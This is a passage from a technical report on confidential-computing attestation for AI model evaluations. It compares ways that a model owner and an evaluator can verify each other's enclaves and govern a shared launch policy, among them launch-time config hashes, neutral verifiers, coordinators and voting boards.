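The *Initdata Specification* sets out how to do this. The list goes into a file that also contains a format version and the name of a hash algorithm. The host hashes the whole file, then cuts bytes off the end of the hash or adds zeros to make it fit the field. A SHA-384 hash fills MRCONFIGID exactly, loses its last 16 bytes in HOST_DATA, and gains 16 zero bytes in CONFIG_ID. The 32 bytes left in HOST_DATA are still enough to prevent anyone from finding a different list that matches an agreed one.

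Two compartments on different platforms therefore show different field values for the same list, so each has to compute the other's expected value from its own copy. The copies must also match byte for byte, since the same entries written in two file formats have different hashes.

The software inside the compartment must hash the list it receives and compare the result with the field in its own evidence. The hardware does not make this comparison, so a dishonest host could put the agreed hash in the field and deliver a different list. Because the software is part of the measured code, a remote party who has examined that code knows that the comparison takes place.

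The host can still read the list because it handles the file in plain text. The file can therefore include measurements, but not prompts or passwords.

### The evaluation with a list in place

In the running example, the procedure has six steps:

1. The company and the evaluator exchange measurements and write one file with two entries, one for the serving program and one for the testing program. Both sign an agreement that contains the file's hash.
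2. The operators start the two compartments, giving each the file and putting its hash in the launch field.
3. Each compartment hashes the file it received and stops if the result does not match its field.
4. Each owner's key service checks the evidence from its own compartment. It compares the measurement, the debug flag and the launch field with the agreement, and only then releases the key to the weights or the prompts.
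5. The compartments connect and exchange evidence. Each looks up the other's measurement under the expected role and confirms that the other received the same list.
6. The testing compartment sends the first prompt.

The toy numbers show which step catches each substitution. The serving and testing programs again have code numbers 17 and 42, which are also their measurements because neither program has slots to fill. The list hash starts at zero and, for each entry, multiplies the total by seven, adds the entry, and keeps the last two digits. For the agreed list (17, 42), the total after the first entry is 17. The second entry gives 7 × 17 + 42 = 161, so the hash is 61. Program 18 is a serving program that leaks prompts.

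| What the operator does | What the evidence shows | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runs program 18 with the agreed list | Serving: measurement 18, field 61 | The testing compartment does not find 18 on its list |
| Runs program 18 and gives both compartments the list (18, 42) | Serving: 18, field 68. Testing: 42, field 68 | The evaluator's key service expects 61 in the field and withholds the prompts |
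| Gives the testing compartment the list (18, 42) but puts 61 in its field | Testing: 42, field 61 | The testing compartment hashes its list, gets 68 and stops |
| Runs the genuine serving program with the list (17, 42, 55), where program 55 records everything sent to it | Serving: 17, field 82 | The testing compartment finds 82 where it expects 61 and refuses to connect |

In the last row, the company might be the attacker, so its own key service would not stop the attack. The serving program is genuine, so its measurement would not reveal the attack either. If that program can pass requests to other programs on its list, only comparing the lists protects the evaluator.

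The same comparison prevents one running copy of the serving compartment from working under two agreements. The company would have to put all the evaluators on one list or start a separate copy for each, which is expensive when each copy needs its own GPUs. For services that keep nothing after answering a request, Zheng and Arden suggest that a caller's list contain a smaller list for the shared service. The caller would then check only that the service had received the smaller list. A serving compartment could qualify if it erased every prompt and answer before taking the next request, and the evaluator would have to confirm from the code that it did.

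### Using the field on one side only

Moving one of the two enclaves' measurements into a launch field is enough to break the circular dependency between them. Momose, Qin, Sakurai and Vij (2025) do this for SGX in *Securing Nested Attestation of Confidential Serverless Computing without Intra-Enclave Isolation*. As Imamura describes the scheme, one enclave has the measurement of a second, called the worker, built into its code. The host launches the worker with the first enclave's measurement bound to the worker's CONFIG_ID. The worker uses that value to check the first enclave, and the first enclave confirms that the same value appears in the worker's evidence.

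Suppose the serving compartment is the worker. The evaluator builds 17 into the testing program, which changes that program's measurement from 42 to 93 under the first toy hash (42 + 3 × 17). The host starts the serving program with 93 in its field, which leaves the serving program's measurement at 17. The testing compartment accepts a peer with measurement 17 and field 93, and the serving compartment accepts a peer with measurement 93. If the host puts any other number in the field, the testing compartment refuses to connect.

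For the evaluator, this restores the main advantage of building reference values into the code. Measurement 93 already determines which serving program the testing compartment will accept, so the evaluator's key service has no separate list to check, though the company's key service still has to check the field. The company can use the same serving program with any number of evaluators, each of whom builds that program's measurement into their own testing program. But if the company changes the serving program, every evaluator has to rebuild their testing program.

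Momose and colleagues also bind a fresh identifier for each worker to CONFIG_ID, which lets the first enclave reject workers that have already been used.

### One program in both compartments

The two compartments could also run the same program in different roles. Each then checks that the other's measurement matches its own, so they need no list. Zheng and Arden credit this workaround to Beekman, Manferdelli and Wagner, who proposed it in *Attestation Transparency* (2016).

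Loading the same program into every enclave works well when one party owns all the code or when the code is public. VC3, a system that runs a customer's data analysis on cloud machines, sends the same program to every machine, and the customer has no reason to hide one part of it from another. Even then, each enclave carries code it never uses. Zheng and Arden thought this impractical for large applications on SGX, which at the time had only about 90 MB of protected memory for enclaves.

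As with the recursion method, two rivals with private code would have to combine it before any enclave exists to protect it. Every change to the scoring code also changes the measurement of the serving compartment, so the company has to approve it again. The evaluator likewise has to re-approve the testing compartment whenever the serving code changes. The evaluator must also confirm that the testing code stays inactive in the serving compartment, and the company must confirm that the serving code stays inactive in the testing compartment.

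### Whether a compartment can judge its own list

Imamura objects that a compartment cannot tell which program an outside reference value stands for, and this objection also applies to the list. An operator who controls both machines could give both compartments the list (18, 42), as in the second row of the table. Each compartment would find that its peer is on the list and that the two lists match, so it would accept the leaky program.

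However, the compartments have nothing to leak at that point because the owners have not yet released any keys. The evaluator's key service runs outside the operator's control. It compares the hash in the evidence with the hash in the signed agreement, finds 68 instead of 61, and withholds the prompts, so the operator has only prevented the evaluation from starting.

Decent relies on a similar outside check, in which clients hold their own copy of the list and connect only to programs that carry the same one. This check also satisfies the ProVerif model's assumption that the program with the secret has the right list.

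Even if the measurements were built into the code, people would still have to decide beforehand whether the code behind a measurement is safe, since a measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it.

The remaining objection is that the owners have one more field to check. A key service that compares only the code measurement would catch a change to built-in reference values, but with a list supplied at launch, it would release the prompts to a testing compartment whose list accepts program 18. An issue filed with Red Hat describes a mistake with the field, in which instructions mixed two hash algorithms and caused the check on start-up data to fail. That mistake blocks the launch, whereas a key service that never checks the field gives no warning. Adding the field seems a modest burden for two organisations that each run a key service and already check the debug flag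 and firmware versions.

Data saved to disk needs separate protection, because the key service may not be involved when a compartment reads it back. SGX can derive a storage key from an enclave's code measurement, which gives every copy of the same program the same key. If the testing compartment saved its prompts under such a key, the operator could restart it with a list that includes the leaky program, and the new copy could decrypt the prompts and send them out. Zheng and Arden prevent this by deriving the storage key from the list as well as the code, so a copy with a different list gets a different key. A legitimate change to the list therefore also makes the old data unreadable, unless the owners arrange to move it first.

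## The case for a neutral component that decides whom to admit

Each compartment still has to examine the other's evidence itself, whether the measurements are in the code or in a list supplied at launch. A testing compartment on an AMD machine may have to read evidence from Intel and NVIDIA, follow both companies' certificate chains, and know which firmware versions they have withdrawn. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for describing reference values, calls it "unrealistic" to expect every relying party to do this.

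A neutral component takes that work off both sides, holds the current list of acceptable measurements and keeps a record of changes to it.

The two organisations should also find it easier to agree on this component's code than on each other's. It contains no serving or scoring code, so neither side has a reason to hide any of it, and both can review the whole source. A company that takes on another evaluator can also have an entry added to the list, without rebuilding the serving program or starting a separate copy for that evaluator.

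### Turning hardware evidence into a common answer

Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, shows what the component can take over. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* describes the process:

1. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the GPU and any other device, hashes it, and puts the hash in the CPU's signed report. Nobody can then swap the GPU evidence on the way.
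2. A module written for each platform checks that the evidence chains back to the manufacturer and extracts the facts in it, such as measurements and firmware versions.
3. An attestation policy compares those facts with reference values and rates each device as affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. It can also rate eight separate aspects. A 2 for executables, for example, means that only approved programs loaded during start-up.
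4. A second policy decides from the ratings which keys the virtual machine may have.

The last policy doesn't need to mention AMD or Intel. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of these ratings so that one policy can cover a mixture of hardware and verifiers.

A compartment could get much of this help without a standing third party. In *TrustMee* (2026), the hardware maker writes and signs the checking code for its own platform, and the attester sends that code, or a reference to it, with its evidence. The verifier measures the code, runs it in a sandbox, and names it in the result. The relying party still has to decide which makers' code to accept, but verifiers don't need built-in support for every platform. This weakens the argument from unfamiliar hardware, but it doesn't keep the list of acceptable software up to date,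 which is the other half of the component's job.

### Auditors who sign measurements in advance

The simplest arrangement does not need a neutral service running when the enclaves connect. Apache Teaclave's enclaves already contain the auditors' public keys, so the host can supply the approved measurements and the auditors' signatures at run time. Each enclave verifies the signatures before it serves any request.

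When two Teaclave enclaves connect over TLS, each attaches an attestation report to its certificate. According to Apache Teaclave's *Attestation in Teaclave*, the receiving enclave first checks the report's signature, then looks for the reported measurement among those the auditors have signed, and finally verifies the certificate, whose public key also appears in the report. Reports are valid for an hour by default.

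An hourly report shows that the machine's state is recent, but the auditors' approval may be much older. Since the host supplies the signatures, it could keep supplying one for a version in which the auditors have since found a flaw. The auditors would need a way to withdraw an approval, which a signature alone does not provide.

Teaclave's public repository contains three made-up auditors for testing, along with their private keys. If someone deployed the platform without replacing these auditors, anyone could use the published keys to sign a program that its enclaves would accept.

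### A notary that holds the current list

AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* (October 2025), written with the digital-asset company Fireblocks, describes a notary that enclaves can query for the current measurements. In its example, two enclaves sign payloads jointly and must check each other. If the set of acceptable programs rarely changes, AWS suggests building their measurements into the code, which works for programs that do not refer to each other in a loop. The notary is for sets that change, or for measurements that nobody can know at build time.

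In the running example, the notary would work like this:

1. The owners build the notary once, on a machine with no network connection and tightly restricted access.
2. The company submits the measurement of the serving program, and the evaluator submits that of the testing program.
3. The notary stores a measurement after K of N authorised signers have approved it, and records where it came from.
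4. When the serving compartment presents its evidence, the testing compartment asks the notary for the approved measurements and compares them. The serving compartment does the same in the other direction.

AWS also allows a trusted build to replace the signers' vote. Fireblocks builds its software inside an enclave that requires several maintainers to sign off on the exact version of the source. The builder can then send the resulting measurement to the notary over an authenticated channel. The sign-off requirement stops someone from building the wrong source, whereas reproducible builds only let others confirm which source a program came from.

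### Coordinators that issue certificates

A coordinator goes further and makes the comparison itself. MarbleRun, a coordinator for SGX enclaves, follows these steps, according to Edgeless Systems:

1. The coordinator starts in its own enclave and creates a root certificate. Its evidence contains its measurement and a hash of that certificate.
2. The administrator checks both and uploads a manifest, a file that lists the measurements of the enclaves allowed to join.
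3. Each enclave creates a key and a temporary certificate, puts the certificate's hash in its evidence, and connects to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator compares the enclave's measurement with the manifest and confirms that the certificate matches the evidence. It then issues the enclave a new certificate under its own root.
5. When two enclaves connect, each checks only that the other's certificate comes from the same coordinator.

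By the last step, attestation has become an ordinary certificate check, which almost any networking software can perform, so the enclaves need no code for reading each other's evidence. An outsider can find out what is running by attesting only the coordinator and reading the manifest.

Contrast, from the same company, does this for whole virtual machines. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* describes separate sections for AMD and Intel reference values, and the coordinator accepts a machine that matches any listed set. A serving compartment on Intel hardware and a testing compartment on AMD hardware could therefore both join, and neither would need logic specific to the other's platform.

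A neutral component can also create keys that neither organisation sees. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) describes an attestation manager in an SGX enclave that can generate and distribute the keys for connections between program modules. Whoever deployed the modules normally has those keys and could decrypt the traffic.

A key broker such as Trustee can give two enclaves a shorter way to identify each other. AWS describes the idea using its own key management service. Both enclaves prove their identity to the service, receive the same secret, and then use it to recognise each other. The method is simple, but the service has to be available whenever two enclaves identify each other this way.

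### What a verifier's operator owes its users

An organisation that runs such a component holds a position much like that of a certificate authority, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) sets out what its users should be able to demand. The Consortium, an industry body, distinguishes between the operator of the hardware, the verification service that runs on it, and the tenants, who write the policies that the service applies. It marks some requirements as mandatory and others as recommended:

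| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Protect their integrity and always apply the current version | Keep them confidential |
| Records | Keep tamper-evident histories of policies, keys and decisions, with the people responsible | |
| Separation | Isolate tenants from one another | Isolate tenants from the service itself |
| Keys | Replace them after a suspected compromise | Replace them periodically and let tenants bring their own |
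| Availability | | Exceed the availability of the applications that depend on the service |

Availability is only a recommendation because customers may decide how much of it to pay for, although the Consortium warns that an outage can be catastrophic for dependent services.

For a model owner and an evaluator, isolation from the service matters more than its place in the right-hand column suggests. The Consortium recommends it because a customer may lose full protection against a malicious cloud provider if that provider runs the verifier. In the running example, the evaluator would be in the same position if the model owner's cloud provider ran the verifier. The Consortium suggests a separate service, a decentralised one, or close monitoring.

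The document also assumes that the attester and the relying party typically belong to the same tenant. Here they belong to rival organisations that share one policy, so isolating tenants does not determine how two of them should govern something together.

Contrast keeps a tamper-evident history of its manifests. Each time someone sets a manifest, the coordinator signs a record that refers to the new and previous manifests by hash, as Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* explains. Altering an old manifest changes its hash and breaks the chain. However, the records sit in ordinary cluster storage, where a cluster administrator can delete them, so a cautious evaluator would keep a copy. The Consortium's requirement also covers the individual decisions made under each policy.

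### If one side captures the component

Whoever controls the component's list can admit any program. If the company got a leaky serving program onto the list, the evaluator's key service would not detect it, because the service checks only the testing compartment, which is genuine. The testing compartment would then send the prompts to the leaky program, because the neutral component had approved it. A tamper-evident record would let the evaluator discover this later, but the company would already have the prompts.

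Running the component in an enclave does not restrain anyone authorised to change the list, so the approval rule has to prevent either organisation from acting alone. With a K-of-N rule, K must be larger than the number of signers on either side. If the company has three signers and the evaluator has two, the threshold must be at least four, because with a threshold of three the company could approve its own program without the evaluator's consent.

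In MarbleRun, everyone with the right to replace the manifest must acknowledge a new one unless the manifest sets a lower threshold, according to Edgeless Systems' *Defining a manifest*. The person who uploads the manifest counts towards the threshold, so a threshold of one lets either organisation act alone. Replacing the whole manifest is a feature of the paid edition.

Contrast accepts a new manifest from the holder of any one listed key, so two rivals who each held a key could each rewrite the entire policy. They can instead leave the list of keys empty, which rules out any later change. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* also describes an option that rejects an update if the history has changed since the sender last checked it. This stops one party from overwriting another's manifest by accident, but not on purpose.

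Whoever holds the administrator's key controls Trustee's policies. NVIDIA notes that Trustee turns away clients without valid evidence from an enclave, but Confidential Containers adds that the default policy for releasing keys makes no guarantee about the software in that enclave. A leaky program on genuine hardware would pass, so the owners have to replace the default before they release anything.

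### What the component learns

A verifier sees the evidence from both sides, including firmware versions and platform identifiers. *SRAS*, by three Intel engineers, gives this as a reason to avoid a shared verifier. A verifier with access to each enclave's location could help one participant mount a co-location attack, in which the attacker runs a program on the same physical machine as the victim's and spies through the shared hardware. *SRAS* also argues that rivals will struggle to agree on a third party, and that regulations in some regions may rule out the obvious candidates.

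Without a neutral component, though, each side shows its evidence directly to the other. A verifier in an enclave can read the evidence and pass on only a verdict, so the company learns that the evaluator's machine is acceptable without learning which firmware it runs. The owners would have to set this up deliberately, because Trustee's token includes the raw evidence along with the ratings. The Consortium regards keeping the evidence secret as an extra layer of defence that makes an attacker's job harder.

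SRAS's solution gives every participant a copy of the same open-source verifying enclave. In the running example, the company's copy would check the serving compartment, the evaluator's copy would check the testing compartment, and each would send the other a signed result. Each compartment's evidence would stay with its owner.

The two copies of the verifying enclave first attest each other and compare hashes of the agreed policy. Rivals can run the same program without merging their private code because the verifying enclave contains none of it. In tests on SGX, the whole procedure took about 0.6 seconds, excluding network delays.

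### When the component fails

How much an outage matters depends on when the compartments need the component. Teaclave's auditors can be offline once they have signed. AWS's notary has to be available whenever a compartment checks a new peer. A coordinator has to be running when a compartment joins, but after that the compartments have certificates and communicate directly, so an evaluation already under way should be able to continue.

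Restarting a coordinator is harder than restarting most services, because its signing keys exist only in protected memory or encrypted storage. Contrast runs one copy of the coordinator by default, and after a restart someone has to supply the secret seed used to derive its keys. With at least three copies, a restarted one can attest a running peer and obtain the seed from it.

The right to recover the component is a form of control. Contrast derives its workloads' secrets from the seed used for recovery, so anyone who can decrypt that seed could also compute those secrets. An evaluator should not leave that role to the company. MarbleRun can require every party to take part in recovery, as Edgeless Systems' *Recovering the Coordinator* describes. Each party decrypts and uploads its own recovery secret, and the coordinator resumes once it has received all of them, or the threshold number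 set in the manifest. Requiring both organisations to take part prevents either from recovering the component alone, but it also lets either one block recovery.

### Who attests the attester

A component that verifies everyone else must itself be verified. Confidential Containers advises running Trustee in a trusted environment, which could be a local server, a trusted third party or another enclave. kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes a company that chose to run Trustee on IBM's Hyper Protect, a separate confidential-computing platform it already used for managing keys. This keeps the administrators of the main cluster away from Trustee. But a customer still needs evidence that the genuine Trustee is running there, and if another service provides that evidence, the customer has to check that service too.

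The regress stops if the compartments can recognise the neutral component by themselves. AWS recommends building the notary's measurement into every enclave that relies on it, provided the notary's code seldom changes. (For a notary that changes often, AWS recommends recognising its signer instead.)

Building in this measurement does not bring back the circular reference, because the notary's code mentions neither compartment and its list arrives only after measurement. Using the first toy hash again, which adds three times the number in a slot to the code number and keeps the last two digits, let the notary's code number be 11. It has no slot, so its measurement is also 11. The owners write 11 into both compartments' slots:

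- Serving: 17 + 3 × 11 = 50
- Testing: 42 + 3 × 11 = 75

The notary's list is then (50, 75), and loading it leaves the notary's measurement at 11. Program 18 is again a leaky serving program, and program 12 is a false notary that approves everything.

| What the operator does | What the evidence shows | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runs program 18 as the serving program | Serving: 51 | The notary does not find 51 on its list |
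| Runs program 12 as the notary | Notary: 12 | The testing compartment expects 11 |
| Runs program 12 and writes 12 into the testing compartment's slot | Testing: 78 | The evaluator's key service expects 75 and withholds the prompts |
| Runs a second copy of the genuine notary with the list (51, 75) | Notary: 11 | No measurement gives it away |

The last row shows that a fixed measurement identifies the notary's program but not the list it holds. One remedy is to build both owners' public keys into the notary's code and have it refuse any list they have not both signed. The second copy would then reject (51, 75), because the evaluator never signed it.

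Another remedy is to recognise one particular copy of the coordinator by its certificate. According to Edgeless Systems, the MarbleRun command that uploads the manifest first attests the coordinator and then saves its root certificate, so that later connections reach the same copy. In February 2025, the company fixed flaws in Contrast and MarbleRun that let an attacker who could redirect network traffic impersonate a coordinator. The entries in OSV, a public database of software flaws, for Contrast (OSV's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025)) and MarbleRun (OSV's *GHSA-w7wm-2425-7p2h* (2025)) state that comparing the root certificate with a known one prevented the attack.

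In MarbleRun's documented procedure, the administrator and outside clients attest the coordinator, while the enclaves only present their own evidence to it. This is enough if the owners give their decryption keys to a coordinator they have checked, because a false coordinator has no prompts or weights to give out. But in the running example, the evaluator's own key service releases the prompts to the testing compartment. The operator could connect that compartment to a false coordinator after the prompts arrive, so the compartment must also be able to recognise the right coordinator.

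The launch-time configuration field can identify which copy of Trustee a compartment uses, without a change to the code. In kvant.cloud's deployment, the start-up file contains Trustee's address and certificate, and the file's hash appears in the evidence. If an administrator points the compartment at another copy of Trustee, the hash changes and the owner's key service can refuse to release anything.

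Someone still has to confirm that measurement 11 belongs to the program the two organisations reviewed. Contrast puts its coordinator's reference values into the command-line tool that its users run. Edgeless Systems acknowledges in *Attestation in Contrast* that this makes the tool the root of trust for the whole deployment. Users can check the values because the builds are reproducible, and Edgeless Systems says anyone can recompute them offline. The company and the evaluator could check their neutral component the same way, by each building it from source on its own machine and comparing the result with the number in both compartments' slots.

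## Who writes and signs the launch policy

The company and the evaluator can each rebuild the neutral component and confirm that it applies its list correctly, but they still have to decide who writes the list. They face the same decision when the measurements are in the code or in a launch file, because hardware and key services enforce a policy whatever it contains.

Each party wants to be able to block any run that uses its secrets, and to stop the other from changing the launch policy alone. Existing systems divide these powers in four main ways.

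### One side sets the conditions

NVIDIA's reference design lets a model provider run its model on another organisation's infrastructure. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the provider defines the approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the model key. The organisation that owns the data decides who may send requests, where the outputs go and which logs to keep.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure in twelve steps. The provider signs the workload image, encrypts the model and writes the policy. The key service then releases the model key under that policy.

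The provider can therefore block any run by withholding the key, and can change the release conditions on its own. The data owner can only decline to send data. In any arrangement, whoever operates the machines can also refuse to launch the workload, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

This division works well when the weights are the main secret, but it leaves the evaluator's data at risk. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider, or against an application that logs the data it handles. For high-assurance deployments, it suggests source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds. The data owner's control over outbound network traffic also helps, because it can stop a program from sending the prompts elsewhere. An evaluator would have that control if the serving compartment ran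 on its own machines, but not in the company's data centre.

Whoever writes the conditions may also not be the only one who decides what they mean. A rule that accepts "approved firmware" depends on who registers the approved values. In NVIDIA's flow, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register them. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the parties responsible for each measured item. For the virtual machine's image, for example, these are the model provider and the platform owner.

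Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) write in *Confidential Space Security Assessment* that an insider who tampered with the store of reference values and policies in Google's service could make the verifier accept altered firmware. They recommend that several people approve every change to that store.

### Each side guards its own keys

In Google's Confidential Space, every owner of confidential data writes its own conditions. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* divides the work among three roles:

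- The workload author writes the program and packages it as a container image.
- The workload operator runs it on a confidential virtual machine in the operator's own cloud project.
- The data collaborators own the encrypted data and decide which workloads may decrypt it.

One organisation can hold several roles, but Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a design in which the holders of all three roles distrust one another. The author and operator roles give no access to the data.

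When the program starts, an attestation service run by Google or Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token listing what it found. Each collaborator's access system lets the program use that collaborator's decryption key only if the token meets the collaborator's conditions. A program that needs everyone's data must satisfy everyone's conditions, so any collaborator can block the run. Each can also change its conditions without the others' agreement, but this puts only its own data at risk. For example, if the company carelessly admits a bad program, that program can decrypt its model weights but not the prompts.

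That safeguard works because both sides' secrets go to the same program. With two compartments, the prompts travel from one to the other, so the evaluator's conditions must also cover the list of peers the testing compartment will accept. Otherwise the company could replace the serving program without the evaluator's consent.

#### Limits on the operator

An operator can change how a program behaves without changing its code, for example by starting it with a different command. The author can prevent this with labels on the container image. Google calls these labels launch policies, a narrower use of the term. Google Cloud's *Launch policies* includes the following:

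| Label | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `allow_cmd_override` | Whether the operator may replace the start-up command | No |
| `allow_env_override` | Which environment variables the operator may set | The author lists them |
| `allow_mount_destinations` | Where the operator may attach extra storage | The author lists the locations |
| `allow_capabilities` | Whether the operator may add Linux privileges | No |
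| `log_redirect` | Whether the program's output may go to external logs | Only on a debug image |

The labels are part of the image, so its digest (the hash that identifies it) covers them. A collaborator who approves a digest also approves the labels, so they should read the labels before approving it.

Collaborators can add their own checks. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists conditions on the image digest, the CPU technology, the operator's overrides and the GPU's confidential mode, among others. The GPU mode can be ON, OFF or DEVTOOLS. Software runs in DEVTOOLS mode much as it does in ON mode, but without the security protections, so a successful test run does not show that those protections are on.

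#### Approving a digest or a signer

A condition can specify one image digest or accept any image signed with a particular key. If it specifies a digest, each collaborator must edit its conditions for every new version. A signing key avoids these edits because the key holder can approve new versions under the existing conditions.

Google illustrates the signing method with two fictional banks. The first bank writes and runs a program that counts the second bank's customers in a given city. The second bank audits the code, signs the image, and accepts only images signed with its own key. Google argues that this is as secure as naming the image's digest, which is true here because the data owner holds the signing key. If the evaluator's conditions accepted any serving image signed by the company, the company could change the program without the evaluator's approval.

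In the example, the data owner's condition does not restrict the city or the destination for the result, both of which the operator supplies on the command line. After one approval, the operator could run the count for every city. In an AI evaluation, the same gap could let the operator choose where the scores go.

### Both sides sign one contract

Azure Confidential Clean Rooms is a Microsoft service for combining several organisations' data inside an enclave. The organisations vote on a shared contract through the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software that keeps a common ledger on several enclaves.

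According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework*, the members of a network agree on a constitution, a set of scripts that determines how they govern it. They can customise the constitution when they create the network or later. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* explains that members sign their proposals and votes, and that the ledger records them in plain text.

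Microsoft's *Azure Clean Room Samples* shows the procedure for an application developer, two data owners and an operator:

1. The operator creates the consortium and registers the members, who check its state before joining.
2. Each member writes a contract fragment describing the data or application it will contribute.
3. The operator merges the fragments and proposes the result. Each member reviews it and votes.
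4. The operator generates a deployment template and an enforcement policy that identifies the running clean room. The members vote on both.
5. The members vote separately on whether application logs and system telemetry may leave the clean room.
6. Each data owner puts its encryption key in its own vault, under a policy that releases it only to the clean room.
7. Before the clean room opens the data, it checks with the consortium that it has consent to run.

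A data owner can block a run by rejecting the contract or withholding its key. If the constitution requires everyone's consent, nobody can change the contract alone once the members have accepted it.

Control is less balanced at the start, because the operator is the only active member and can admit the others by its own vote. A dishonest operator could also admit members it controls. An evaluator invited to join should therefore inspect the membership and the constitution before activating its own membership.

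The sample scripts accept the deployment template and enforcement policy without verifying them. That is fine for a demonstration, but a real vote is useful only if the voter has compared the policy with the contract. Generating the enforcement policy from scratch takes 10 to 15 minutes, so each member could realistically do it independently.

Members can also add documents after the clean room has started, because the application fetches them from the consortium while it runs. If an evaluator supplied the scoring rules this way, a new document could change the test without changing any measurement, so the company would have to review documents as carefully as code.

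Microsoft still offered the service only as a limited preview in May 2026. Its *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms Preview* tells customers to use the preview for testing and feedback, not in production.

### A board approves every change

*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes PALAEMON, a system built for a dispute much like the one in the running example. A software company supplies machine-learning code, a customer supplies training data, and neither may see the other's contribution. The software company also wants to limit how many models the customer can produce.

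PALAEMON runs in an SGX enclave, checks applications and gives them their keys. Each policy lists the permitted measurements, the start-up command, the expected state of the files and the secrets to release. It can also restrict which machines may run the application.

A policy can also name a board, with a certificate and the address of an approval service for each member. Whenever a client tries to create, read, change or delete the policy, PALAEMON contacts the board and proceeds only if enough members approve. A member can be a person who logs in with two-factor authentication, a program that analyses source code, or an organisation that validates software for others.

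Gregor and colleagues assume that at most f of the n stakeholders are dishonest or careless at any time. If f + 1 stakeholders approve a change, at least one of those approving it must be trustworthy. With five stakeholders, of whom up to two may be dishonest or careless, a change needs three approvals.

One honest approval may not be enough when the parties are rivals, because an honest engineer at the company could approve a change that suits the company but exposes the evaluator's prompts. Gregor and colleagues therefore let some members hold a veto, such as a data provider that shares its data only on that condition. They report that, in practice, the parties usually require every member to approve every policy change.

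Only clients with the certificate used to create the policy can propose changes to it. If the company created the policy and kept that certificate to itself, the evaluator could approve or reject the company's changes but could not propose its own.

Approvals add little delay. In tests, an approval service handled about 210 requests per second before delays rose sharply, and a reply from another continent took up to 1.36 seconds. PALAEMON checked an application in about 15 milliseconds, compared with 280 to 295 milliseconds through Intel's attestation service. If a policy changes a few times during an evaluation, nearly all the delay would come from people reading the proposed changes.

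A company that converts handwritten documents into digital data also used PALAEMON in production. Processing an image took 1,202 milliseconds on average, compared with 323 without protection. This 3.7-fold slowdown comes from running the whole application under PALAEMON, so it is a poor measure of how much time a board adds.

#### Approval through smart contracts

dstack, a system for running containers in enclaves, replaces the board with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* describes two levels of contract. Each application has its own AppAuth contract, which lists the permitted code versions and states who must approve an upgrade. A global contract, KmsAuth, keeps the register of permitted applications and operating system images.

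To update an application, its developers submit the new version's hash to the AppAuth contract. The designated key holders sign, and the blockchain records each signature. When enough have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list and KmsAuth updates its records. dstack's key service follows KmsAuth, then starts giving the application's keys to the new version.

If the company and the evaluator both had to sign, neither could add a program without the other's approval. But they would also have to find out who controls KmsAuth, because someone able to approve a different operating system image there could change the software beneath the application without changing the AppAuth contract.

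An approved update also receives the keys that decrypt the application's existing data, so anyone who signs it is trusting the new code with everything the old version stored.

### When there are only two voters

Microsoft's *Governance* gives the example of a strict majority among four equal members, which requires three votes. Among two members, a strict majority requires both votes, so majority rule is the same as unanimity and each party has a veto.

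If the cloud operator is added as a third voter, as in the clean-room samples, two votes are enough, so the company and the operator can overrule the evaluator. A company that is a major customer of the operator might find its vote easy to get.

Microsoft also publishes a sample voting rule in which a majority can accept a proposal but any member can veto it. The order of voting matters because CCF counts the votes each time a new one arrives and carries out a proposal as soon as the rule accepts it. If the company and the operator vote yes before the evaluator votes, the proposal passes and the evaluator's veto comes too late. Requiring a yes from every affected party avoids this problem.

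The arithmetic behind PALAEMON's threshold shows why two parties cannot have safety and guaranteed progress together. Let t be the number of approvals required:

- To stop dishonest members from passing a change by themselves, t must be at least f + 1.
- To let honest members pass a change without the dishonest ones, t must be at most n − f.

Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1. With two parties, one of which may be dishonest, t would have to be at least 2 and at most 1. Requiring both approvals keeps the policy safe, but either party can then stall it by withholding approval. PALAEMON does not prevent this, because Gregor and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model.

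Unanimity can also trap a party that changes its mind. If the evaluator finds a flaw in the serving program after approving it, and removing the program needs both approvals, the company can keep the flawed version on the list. The arrangements differ considerably on this point:

| Arrangement | Who can admit a new program alone | Who can stop later runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider writes the policy (NVIDIA) | The model provider | The model provider, by withholding the model key |
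| Each owner guards its keys (Confidential Space) | Each owner, for its own data | Any owner whose data the run needs |
| Shared contract (Azure Clean Rooms) | Nobody, if every member must consent | Any data owner, by removing its key from its vault |
| Board with unanimous approval (PALAEMON) | Nobody | Nobody, if the shared policy holds all the keys |
| Smart contract with two signatures (dstack) | Nobody, apart from changes made through KmsAuth | Depends on the contract's rule for removals |

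Two parties would do better with different rules for loosening and tightening the policy. Admitting a program should require both parties' signatures, but either party should be able to stop further releases of its own secrets. PALAEMON supports something similar for shared software. An application's policy can import the list of versions that the software's supplier considers safe, and the application runs only with versions that both policies permit. If the supplier withdraws a version, the application can no longer run with it, and no further vote is needed.

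### A policy for the running example

A short policy for the evaluation could look like this, with the earlier toy measurements in place of real hashes:

```
Serving program:    measurement 17
Testing program:    measurement 42
CPUs:               Intel TDX, debug mode off,
                    firmware at the agreed version or later
Serving GPU:        NVIDIA H100, confidential mode ON
Operator settings:  none, apart from this file
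Logs:               none may leave either compartment
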